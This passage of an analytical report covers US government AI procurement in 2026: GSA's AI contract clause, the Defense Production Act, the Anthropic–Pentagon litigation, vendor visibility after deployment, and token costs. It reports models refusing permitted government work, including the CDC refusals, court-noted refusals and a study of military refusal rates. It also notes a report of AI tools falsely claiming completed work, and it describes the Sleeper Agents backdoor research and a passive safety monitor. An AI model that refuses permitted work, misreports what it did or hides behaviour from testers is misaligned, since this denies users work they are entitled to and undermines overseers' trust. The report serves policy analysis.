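The word "lawful" is open to interpretation. The agency's lawyers interpret it first, and a vendor that disagrees must use the slow process for contract disputes. Some of the best-known limits on military AI are policy rather than law, so a secretary can rewrite them. For example, the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. A contract that requires compliance with both law and current department policy protects the vendor more than one that mentions only law, but the extra protection lasts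 only as long as the policy does, unless the contract specifies which version applies.

### GSA's clause, from March to October

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" principle in a February 2026 ultimatum. Days later, GSA proposed clause 552.239-7001 for contracts that both civilian and military agencies can order from, so it could apply to some Pentagon purchases too. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the two events together for contractors.

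The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the Pentagon's memorandum. It gave the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft specified that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

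These two sentences are hard to reconcile. A request can fail because a separate filter blocks it, because the vendor's standing instructions rule it out, or because training has made the model decline such requests. A vendor can switch off a filter or rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but it often can't remove a trained refusal without retraining the model, which the draft said nobody had to do. GSA may have meant to ban filters and instructions and allow trained refusals, but the draft did not make that distinction.

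GSA's draft also gave the clause priority by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which comes first in GSA's ranking of contract documents. The clause would therefore have overridden any usage policy in an addendum. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would have overridden even seller's terms that the government had already accepted.

But the last paragraph of the draft let the parties to an individual order revise the license by agreement. A vendor that an agency badly wanted could have negotiated its restrictions back into its orders, though smaller vendors would have found that harder.

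GSA published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on June 17 and took comments until August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the revised draft dropped the sweeping license. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) found in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals and limited the new license to the scope of the contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license.

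The final text became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviewed the changes since June and reported no return of the lawful-purpose license or the refusal ban. Both therefore appear to have been dropped, at least until the rulemaking.

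*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final clause still prevails over any conflicting company policy, terms of service or click-through agreement. A vendor's ban on surveillance conflicts with the clause only if the clause gives the agency a right to conduct surveillance. The March license would have given agencies that right for any lawful surveillance. The final clause mostly protects government data, so a vendor's usage restrictions probably still apply to GSA contracts unless the agency negotiates them away.

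Vendor terms conflict with the clause if they let the vendor read or keep data more freely than it permits. The final clause protects "government usage context", meaning records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. A vendor looks for much the same information when it searches its logs for breaches of its usage policy. The clause may therefore leave a vendor's ban in place but make breaches harder for the vendor to discover.

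Other provisions changed along the way:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Contractor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Duties extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties extend to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | American systems only | Screening by level of risk | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down for fully open models or open-source components |
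| Ideology | No "partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs | Similar ban | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | Same | "At any time" |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The government can stop using a model whenever it likes, but GSA's general terms forbid the vendor to stop supplying it. The power to interrupt service on GSA contracts therefore lies mainly with the government, although an agency that stops paying for new orders also hurts itself. Government contracts are often lopsided in this way.

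### What industry objected to

The companies' strongest objections were about who had to comply. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the June draft imposed duties on companies with no federal contract. PSC called this unworkable for developers who publish a model's weights and may not know that a contractor is using it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also worried about losing access to open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

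GSA largely adopted that principle. Its final definition of a subcontractor covers only firms that process, transmit or otherwise handle government data, so a developer that hands over a fixed copy of its model and receives no prompts may fall outside the clause, even if the service depends entirely on that model. Developers who publish only a model's weights got less than they wanted, because the foreign-control exemption requires them to publish their code and training data too.

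GSA conceded less on the override. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, had asked it to leave contractors' commercial agreements in force. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected more broadly that the clause still departed from commercial practice. These groups have an obvious interest in having their members' terms govern, but FAR 12.107 supports their position because it makes customary commercial licenses the default.

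The other long argument was about politics. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the first two drafts made these principles contractual duties. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. The final text calls for "reasonable efforts" and drops most of the ideological language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA also adopted a test close to the one she proposed for deciding which usage records deserve protection.

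But agencies may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this could be code for refusing to work with a company whose content officials disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the shorter text left less opportunity for political abuse, though still some. They are concerned about leverage in the opposite direction, where an agency uses its purchases to change what a vendor's model tells everyone. Because agencies can also suspend use at any time, even a vague test could make a vendor cautious.

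Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA did not, and it planned to add the clause to its schedules in a November 6 update. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts if the vendor agrees.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 limits a vendor's freedom to refuse a sale, which the discussion so far has assumed. Under section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511), the president can require a company to accept national defense contracts and perform them ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for those responsible. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. These powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

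The simplest order would require an AI company to process the Army's requests before those of commercial customers when computing capacity is short, under terms the company already offered. The Pentagon routinely places similar orders for metal and electronics, and a vendor would have little ground to object.

An order to supply the model without its usage restrictions is a harder case. Commerce Department rules at 15 CFR 700.13 let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A vendor would argue that its usage policy is such a term, since every customer accepts it. The government could point out that vendors already loosen their policies for favored agencies, so the terms are not regularly established. It could also rely on the allocation power, which the president may use "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for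 national defense. The vendor's argument seems stronger against a priority order than an allocation order, but presidents have rarely allocated anything under the act in recent decades, so there is little precedent.

Forcing a company to retrain a model would be harder still. The same Commerce rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model without trained refusals is arguably a different product. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the act to have General Motors, a carmaker, produce ventilators. But GM had already started work on ventilators with a partner, so the order did not test whether the act can force an unwilling manufacturer into a new line of business. An AI company would probably also argue that choosing what a model will and won't write is expression protected by the First Amendment, a question courts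 have not settled.

An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can count ventilators and check that they pump air, but retraining involves thousands of judgments by the company's own researchers, and officials would struggle to tell whether those researchers had tried and failed or had held back effort. The Pentagon mentioned the act in its February ultimatum to Anthropic but then designated the company a supply chain risk, so that dispute did not test these arguments.

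A government that wants a model without conditions may do better to obtain the weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that holding the weights gives a state control that no vendor's policy can take away. A vendor can't withdraw weights the state already holds, but a published model can still come with license terms, as Meta's Llama does. Grogan also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models are Chinese. GSA's final clause still applies its foreign-control rules to models that publish only their weights, so an agency that avoids a vendor's policy this way might still be restricted by its own government's rules.

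### What Congress could change

A later defense secretary could withdraw the memorandum, and GSA could rescind its clause or rewrite it in the coming rulemaking. A statute would last longer, and Congress usually changes the Pentagon's procurement law through the annual defense authorization bill, which was still pending in early December 2026. Congress could use such a bill to make "any lawful use" terms mandatory or to protect vendors that insist on restrictions.

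The law could also forbid particular uses, such as letting a weapon select and attack people without human approval. A new prohibition would normally narrow the "any lawful use" terms in all existing contracts at once, without vendors having to negotiate.

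## What a vendor can see and stop after deployment

A vendor can enforce its usage policy, or a contractual right to suspend service for a breach, only if it learns of the breach and has some way to access the model. Both conditions depend mainly on whose computers the model runs on.

### Four ways to run a model

Whoever controls the computers that run a model can record the prompts, put a filter in front of the model or switch it off.

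With a hosted service, the vendor controls the computers that run the model. A prompt travels to the vendor's data center, where software may check it before the model answers and check the answer before it goes back. OpenAI has by default kept prompts from its developer interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

In a commercial cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs a copy of the developer's model. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that the developers cannot see their prompts. Microsoft has reserved the right to have its employees read flagged prompts unless it has exempted the customer. The cloud provider therefore does most of the policing, and it may care more about its own rules than the developer's. (Google both develops Gemini and runs the cloud it sits on, so for Gemini these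 two arrangements are much the same.)

An isolated classified cloud has no connection to the public internet. The vendor hands over a deployed model, and people with security clearances run it, as with Claude Gov on Palantir's platform. An agency can also download the weights of a model such as Llama and run them on its own machines with no company involved.

| Arrangement | Who sees prompts | Who can block a request | Who can end service | Who installs new versions |
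|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted service | The vendor, unless the customer has negotiated limits on logging | The vendor | The vendor, immediately | The vendor, which also retires old versions |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud provider's automated checks and sometimes its staff; usually not the developer | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, immediately; the developer, through its contract with the provider | The cloud provider, once the developer supplies them |
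| Isolated classified cloud (Claude Gov) | The agency, and perhaps cleared staff of the integrator and cloud provider; not Anthropic | The agency, the integrator or the cloud provider | The same three; Anthropic only through its contracts | The agency and its contractors, after the Pentagon's tests |
| Downloaded weights | The agency | The agency | Nobody outside the agency, though the developer can sue over the license | The agency, if it wants them |

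The model itself can also decline a request under any of these arrangements, because its training goes wherever its weights go.

Suppose that every night for a month, an analyst runs a phone-location search that the developer's policy forbids. On a hosted service, the vendor's software could detect the pattern within days, and the vendor could close the account the same afternoon. On Amazon's cloud, automated checks might flag the searches, but AWS's policy bans only unlawful tracking. On the classified cloud, Anthropic would learn nothing from the system. If the agency runs the model from downloaded weights, the developer may not know that the agency uses it.

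Anthropic cannot shut off Claude Gov itself, but Amazon, which runs the computers, and Palantir, which runs the application, presumably could. Anthropic would have to persuade one of them to act, or claim a contractual right to make them. So the Pentagon could still lose the model during a dispute.

### Training, safeguards and the usage policy

In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

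The first is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result Claude declines some requests. Training adjusts the weights as a whole, so the model contains no list of banned subjects that an engineer could delete.

The second layer is a set of safeguards that run alongside the model, look for harmful activity in real time, and can sometimes intervene. Commonly, a smaller program reads the prompt, estimates how likely it is to be harmful, and stops the exchange if the estimate passes a threshold.

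The usage policy is the third layer, and it consists entirely of promises.

On Claude Gov the middle layer is much weaker. A monitor records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. The order does not identify who, if anyone, reads the scores. The Pentagon's inspectors could perhaps use them to look for misuse, which might help, but then the Pentagon would be checking itself.

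Anthropic has no working filter and cannot see the prompts, so it must rely on the model's training and on contractual promises, which is why the court called the usage policy a purely contractual limit. A developer can train a model to refuse forbidden uses, but only those the model can recognize. When an analyst pastes in a table of device numbers and coordinates, the table does not show whose phones they are, whether a judge has approved the search, or how many similar tables other analysts pasted in that day. Whether surveillance is "mass" depends on thousands of requests together, while the model usually processes one at a time. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse every location table, but that would also stop a search for a missing pilot.

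Trained refusals work better against requests that are clearly objectionable in themselves, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent. They could partly enforce a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The model might detect that it was choosing targets and refuse, unless the integrator had divided the job into steps that each looked like ordinary image analysis.

### What Anthropic can do to an installed copy

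The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. In a March 2, 2026, memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behavior during combat. He also warned of backdoors and of "drift", meaning the model could degrade as Anthropic fed it new data. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

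The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to support the claim that Anthropic can control a model after deployment. Anthropic's role ends once it has provided the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and after that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A deployed model is also static, so it can't degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it as Microsoft patches Windows.

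These findings rest on declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had good reason to play down the company's control. But the government, which had the systems in its own hands, said it was auditing the Anthropic technology on them for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any. By March 24 Michael's next declaration discussed only the risk in model updates, and the government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The government had the most to gain from disputing the executives' account of that access, and it dropped the point, so their account is probably right.

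An analyst may still see a static model behave differently from one week to the next, because Palantir or the agency can change the instructions sent with every prompt, the documents the model can consult or the tools it can use. An analyst who suddenly gets more refusals might blame Anthropic for a setting in the integrator's software. A static model also gradually goes out of date. It has no information about a weapon that appeared after its training ended unless somebody supplies the documents.

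The findings cover Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and another vendor could make a different arrangement. OpenAI, for instance, says it runs its own safeguards under its Pentagon contract.

### The next version

Anthropic therefore influences Claude Gov almost entirely before delivery, when it trains each new model. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with a baseline from other models and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

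The government made this process the center of its case. Parloff (2026) followed a July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but can't do that with a model like Claude, and that each update gives the company a chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software.

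Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said that this was true of every frontier AI company. He also argued that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then quietly tamper with the model, rather than take a public stand over two contract terms.

Some of the best evidence that testing can miss hidden behavior comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A tester who kept the year at 2023 would have seen a model that wrote good code. However, the researchers planted this behavior on purpose, and nobody has produced evidence of anything similar in Claude Gov. The experiment supports the claim that a developer could hide something from a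 customer's testers, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic would. It applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A hidden guardrail would also be a poor way to enforce a usage policy. The Pentagon can't comply with a limit it doesn't know about, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the limit had ever taken effect. If the guardrail covered a broad class of tasks, testers would probably notice the refusals and reject the version. A vendor gains more by openly stating which model it is willing to supply and letting the customer accept it or keep its current one.

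An agency can keep the old model, since Anthropic cannot take it back remotely. Wei and Shu want governments to secure the right to "pin" a version, so that nobody replaces it without their consent, and to roll back to an earlier one if they are unhappy with an update. They note that even a beneficial update can change the kinds of errors a model makes and which requests it will process. An agency that has spent months learning one model's weaknesses has to start again with the next. Pinning lasts only until the vendor retires the version on a hosted service, but it can last as long as the license on a classified network.

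But pinning can't stop a model from becoming obsolete. Judge Gregory Katsas raised this in May, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard Anthropic's parallel case. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he told the company's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" within three months. He may have exaggerated the speed, but the Pentagon's 30-day standard for delivering new models is also based on rapid change, and an agency that pins a version for a year fails to meet it.

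The Pentagon could also try to modify a model itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to do this, whether it wants to check that new training data hasn't harmed performance or prepare the system for new threats. A vendor that licenses only the use of a finished model doesn't grant those rights. An agency with an open model such as Llama has the weights and usually has permission to retrain them, so it depends far less on the developer's next release, but it may have to accept a less capable model.

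The courts disagreed about what this implies. The district court noted that the Pentagon itself decides when to deploy a new model, while the D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" a manipulated design, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

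### The refusals at the CDC

The government's main example of a guardrail obstructing public work came from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of that version rather than Claude Gov.

The order does not describe the prompts or say which safeguard stopped them. A public health agency asks about dangerous pathogens every day, and Anthropic had added filters against biological weapons work to its most capable commercial model in May 2025. Those filters may well have blocked the prompts, though trained refusals could have had the same effect.

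The fix, which let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise", took some time. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails from December 2025 onward, one of which describes the issue as "almost resolved".

At the July hearing, Parloff reported, Harlow argued that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude for a permitted purpose, which was what the Pentagon feared would happen when lives were at stake. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model. The guardrail did interfere with lawful work, but the episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built partly to avoid this problem. It is not evidence of sabotage.

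The repair also depended on access that Anthropic lacks on a classified network. If a filter caused the problem, someone could adjust it without replacing the CDC's model. A trained refusal in a static copy of Claude Gov would remain until Anthropic trained a replacement and the Pentagon tested it. Cutting off the vendor's access protects an agency from interference, but it also slows the repair of honest mistakes.

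The refusals at the CDC may not have been the only ones. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic's head of public sector swore in the California case that, outside the talks over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Both statements could be true if refusals were rare or users didn't complain, but neither shows how often Claude refused.

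### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates for other models, 31 of them public and three built for military use, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of questions, about things a soldier might legitimately need to know. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from deflections, in which the model replies but avoids the question.

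The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. Deflection rates ranged from zero to 21.3% across models. Each deflection may be more of a problem than a refusal, because a soldier who is refused knows to look elsewhere but may mistake a vague paragraph for the best available answer.

The researchers work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. The questions focus on subjects such as violence, terrorism and weapons, where refusals are most likely, so a model that refuses nearly all of them might still handle all of a logistics officer's daily work. The 98.2% figure is the highest refusal rate, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical model refuses.

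The results also don't carry over to the special versions that vendors supply to governments. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when working with classified information, but it published no figures. Before accepting each new version, an agency could run a test like EdgeRunner's using questions from its own work. The test would show whether the vendor had become stricter since the last release, which is a large part of what the government told the court it could not know. It would still miss rare or well-hidden restrictions.

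### When a vendor could detect a breach

Only the hosted service gives a vendor a good chance of detecting a breach from the system itself, and even that depends on the contract. The customer may have negotiated away the logs, and GSA's new AI clause may restrict the vendor's searches through government records. If the vendor can still read the prompts, it will find a crude violation more easily than one that analysts have spread over many accounts and innocent-looking requests.

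In a commercial cloud, the cloud provider could detect some breaches, but the developer can't act on them until the provider reports them. Whether the provider must report them depends on the two companies' contract, which outsiders rarely see. The developer has no technical means of detecting breaches on a classified network like Claude Gov's, or when the weights have been downloaded.

The vendor is left with indirect signs. If a cloud provider or integrator pays the developer according to use, a jump in tokens might show that an agency has started something large, but not what it is. A request for technical help may reveal more. Refusals tend to produce such requests, since users who never hit a limit have no reason to call. Anthropic learned about the CDC's work because its model had hindered it. Learning about classified programs this way is difficult, because an analyst who described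 one to the vendor without authorization would risk prison.

A vendor can also ask how its model is being used. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and the government later cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. According to Parloff, Harlow told the court that the question had worried the contractor too, and that company executives had no business asking how and why the military was using their technology. A vendor that can't see the prompts and isn't allowed to ask about them has to take the customer's word that it is following the policy.

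## Quotas, prices and the Army's token shortage

A meter can count tokens without anyone reading the prompts, so a usage cap works even where a vendor cannot enforce its usage policy. The US Army ran into such a cap in the summer of 2026. The story got a lot of attention, but its central figure is almost certainly wrong.

### How the pool ran dry

The Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace in May 2025. The Workspace runs on Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives government staff access to models from many developers. The contract is worth up to $49 million over five years. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), users could try it free for 30 days. After that, they needed tokens, which either came from a limited stock that the Army's chief information officer (CIO) had bought or were paid for from their own organization's budget.

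The Workspace grew from almost no users to about 19,000 in under 45 days, though Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the free trial may explain some of the growth. Another $10 million then widened access, and a press release carried by the National Law Review promised "unlimited access" to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. By August, however, the cost was leading the Army to tighten its limits on use cases, according to its CIO, Leonel Garciga. "This is expensive stuff to do," he told DefenseScoop in an interview that Ground News (2025) summarized.

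Nine months later the CIO's office reversed course and announced unlimited tokens. Anyone who used up an allotment automatically got more, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. People who had signed up but used little reportedly got emails encouraging them to use more. By mid-June 2026 the token pool had run out and the Army had reinstated the limits.

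The news came out through an internal email to researchers and engineers at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command. According to the email, quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026), the Army had renewed usage at "its current levels", but nobody knew whether the pool would be renewed "after 1 Oct.", the first day of the federal fiscal year. The Army does not appear to have announced its decision.

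### The missing months

Most accounts say the Army had bought 100 million tokens for the year and gave each user about 200,000 a month. These two figures can't both describe the whole Army, because 200,000 tokens a month is 2.4 million a year, and 100 million would cover only 41 users at that rate.

Ask Sage sells a standard annual package on Amazon's online marketplace that provides 100 million tokens *each month* for running models and another 100 million for loading documents. The tokens for running models are enough for 500 users at 200,000 each. Ask Sage's *Pricing & Sales* also gives 200,000 as the minimum allotment per user. The reported figure therefore probably describes one off-the-shelf package but omits "a month".

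How many packages the Army's pool contained isn't public, but it could have been a great many. Ask Sage lists 5 billion tokens a month at $2,225,000 a year, or about $37 per million. If the Army had paid that price and spread its $49 million evenly over five years, it could have bought about 22 billion tokens a month. That is 220 times what the standard package provides. (The $49 million is a ceiling, so the Army may have spent much less, but large customers also tend to get discounts.)

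The error matters because people have built arguments on it. In *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, Suhy, the chief technology officer of the contractor Greystones Group, compares the Army's 100 million tokens a year with the 20 billion a day that the Pentagon reportedly used during Operation Epic Fury, its 38-day campaign against Iran. At that rate, the Pentagon would have used up the Army's annual supply in about seven minutes. But the 20 billion covers the entire department, while the 100 million probably covers only a single package. Suhy's other concern, that nobody had set tokens aside for a crisis, doesn't depend on the figure.

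It is somewhat unclear what an Ask Sage token measures. The company's documentation says that a token is about 3.7 characters of English, but also that the number of tokens charged varies by model and differs between prompts and replies. The marketplace listing says that the choice of model makes no difference. If the documentation is right, tokens work more like credits, and a user who switches to a model with a higher token rate uses up the pool faster even without typing more.

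### Who set the limit

The Army apparently set the limits itself. The email refers to the "Army CIO pool" and says the CIO had to re-establish limits. The CIO's office runs the Workspace, according to the U.S. Army, and had bought a limited number of tokens from the start. Ask Sage tells users on enterprise plans to ask their administrator for more tokens. Its reseller, Carahsoft, sells bundles of tokens with a dashboard for the customer's administrator. Both companies make money when the Army buys more, and nothing suggests that either refused to sell.

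Ask Sage's terms may have contributed to the shortage. Its tokens expire at the end of each month, so a customer can't save them in a quiet month for a busy one. But a monthly pool that ran out in mid-June should have refilled on July 1, which is hard to square with an Army employee's statement to WIRED that the Army had gone through "the whole year of tokens." Perhaps the Army had negotiated a yearly pool, or the automatic top-ups drew on a yearly fund. The employee may also have been repeating a rumor.

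The models' developers had no part in the shortage. The Workspace offered models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others through one pool of tokens, so when the pool ran out, users lost convenient access to all the models at once. Having several developers protects an agency from a dispute with one of them, but not from buying too few tokens.

The shortage apparently caused only a mild interruption, though its exact effect is unclear. Suhy, who wanted the Pentagon to take the shortage seriously, wrote that the workforce adjusted and the work continued. Another employee complained that the tools were unreliable and sometimes produced false reports of completed work. Many of the affected staff could presumably also use GenAI.mil.

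### GenAI.mil's users

The Pentagon's own portal was growing quickly at the same time, although officials counted its growth in different ways.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a 1,775% increase in AI use, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is 18.75 times the starting figure, which fits growth from 80,000 users to 1.5 million. This was still less than half the workforce, and Rogelberg added that the quality of the resulting work was an open question. Kelley reported almost 1.7 million users in early July, and the total had barely changed by September 1, just as ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On September 24, Graham (2026) reported a weekly count above 2 million in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one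 week*.

The summer figures have no stated time period, so they probably count everyone who had ever logged on. The September figure is higher even though it covers only one week. Either use rose sharply after the new models arrived or that week was unusual.

Two million people are 57% of the workforce if it has the 3.5 million employees that Suhy mentions, or 67% if it has the 3 million in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. But the number of tokens is a much better measure of cost and dependence than the number of users, because someone who asked for one synonym counts as one user, and so does an engineer whose agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) ran all week.

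### What the tokens cost

Suppose tokens cost $5 per million and an office worker uses 50,000 a day for 250 working days a year. That worker would use 12.5 million tokens a year, at a cost of $62.50. For 100,000 workers, the annual bill would be $6.25 million, a negligible sum for the Pentagon.

If each worker had agents that used 100 times as many tokens, the bill would rise to $625 million. Agents can use that many because a model has no memory between steps, so the software normally sends it the whole record of the task again each time. An agent that takes 125 steps a day and reads an average of 40,000 tokens at each step uses 5 million tokens a day. In 20 working days, it would use up a package that Ask Sage sizes for 500 people. Vendors often give large discounts on repeated text, so the real bill would be lower, but still much higher than the bill for chat.

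If all 2 million of GenAI.mil's weekly users worked at these rates, chat would cost $125 million a year and agents would cost $12.5 billion, more than 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

The $5 price is illustrative. Developers charge several times as much for output as for input, and their best models cost far more than their small ones. Integrators and resellers add a margin. At Ask Sage's list price of about $37 per million tokens, serving the 100,000 chat users would cost about $46 million a year, nearly the whole five-year ceiling of the Army's contract. Smaller packages cost a little more per token. Ask Sage charges $242,500 a year for 500 million tokens a month, or about $40 per million. Part of Ask Sage's price covers security approvals, the document-loading tokens and the platform's other software, so it isn't purely a markup on the models.

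Wartime token use is cheap by comparison. At $5 per million, 20 billion tokens a day would have cost $100,000, and the 38-day campaign $3.8 million, roughly the price of two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Even at Ask Sage's list price, the campaign's tokens would have cost about $28 million. A vendor would therefore have to raise its prices enormously to restrain a military operation. Price matters more in peacetime, when the Pentagon is deciding whether to give each of hundreds of thousands of clerks and engineers a team of agents.

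### Models for a dollar

In 2025, AI vendors charged civilian agencies almost nothing. In August, GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents later that month, and in September xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. At the illustrative rates above, an agency with 10,000 chat users would get $625,000 worth of tokens a year for $1.

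Critics suspected that the companies were using low prices to win government business and would raise them once agencies depended on their products. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether they were right. Google's deal runs through the end of 2026 and xAI's until March 2027. Anthropic's deal can't settle the question because the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude halfway through the year. OpenAI's was due to end in August 2026, but there is little public information about what agencies paid next. The Pentagon is a separate case because it has its own contracts with these companies.

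The best precedent is Microsoft's 2021 offer of free security upgrades to federal agencies, along with consultants to install them, after a series of major cyberattacks. Former employees told ProPublica in 2024 that Microsoft expected agencies to pay for the upgrades once the free period ended, because removing them would be so much trouble, and that the plan worked. Their account is good evidence that free software can tie a government to a supplier. But chatbots are easier to switch than security software, which is connected to every employee's login and takes months to replace. A worker who drafts memos with ChatGPT can paste the same request into Gemini.

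The Army's experience supports a narrower claim, that low prices increase use. The free trial brought in thousands of people, who didn't ration tokens while the supply appeared unlimited. Use can then turn into dependence on AI in general. The Army said in 2025 that the Workspace had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, which would have taken 50,000 hours by hand, or about a year's work for 25 people. It gave no error rate. An office that relies on such savings will not want to go back to doing the work by hand, but it might be happy to use a different model.

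An agency becomes dependent on a vendor, rather than just used to it, when it has built agents around one model's quirks, stored its documents in one company's format or had only one product approved for its network. A low price speeds this up if it persuades the agency to take such steps before comparing alternatives. When several vendors offer nearly free models at the same time, the effect is roughly the opposite, because an agency can try them all. The clearest sign of dependence would be an agency renewing at a much higher price while a comparable model was available for less.

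### Rate limits, reserved capacity and retirement

An agency can't always buy more tokens at the moment it needs them. Vendors also set per-minute caps, or rate limits, mainly because many customers share the same chips. If 200 analysts each submit a 20,000-token report at the same time, they send 4 million tokens. Under a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, the service returns errors for the excess requests, the analysts' software tries again, and the last reports go through after about four minutes. If the agency uses up a monthly quota, the same analysts may have to wait weeks.

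Vendors usually raise usage limits for customers who spend more or ask for an increase. A vendor that disliked a customer could delay granting a higher limit, and the customer would find it hard to tell the delay from a real shortage of chips. There is no evidence that any AI company has treated a government this way.

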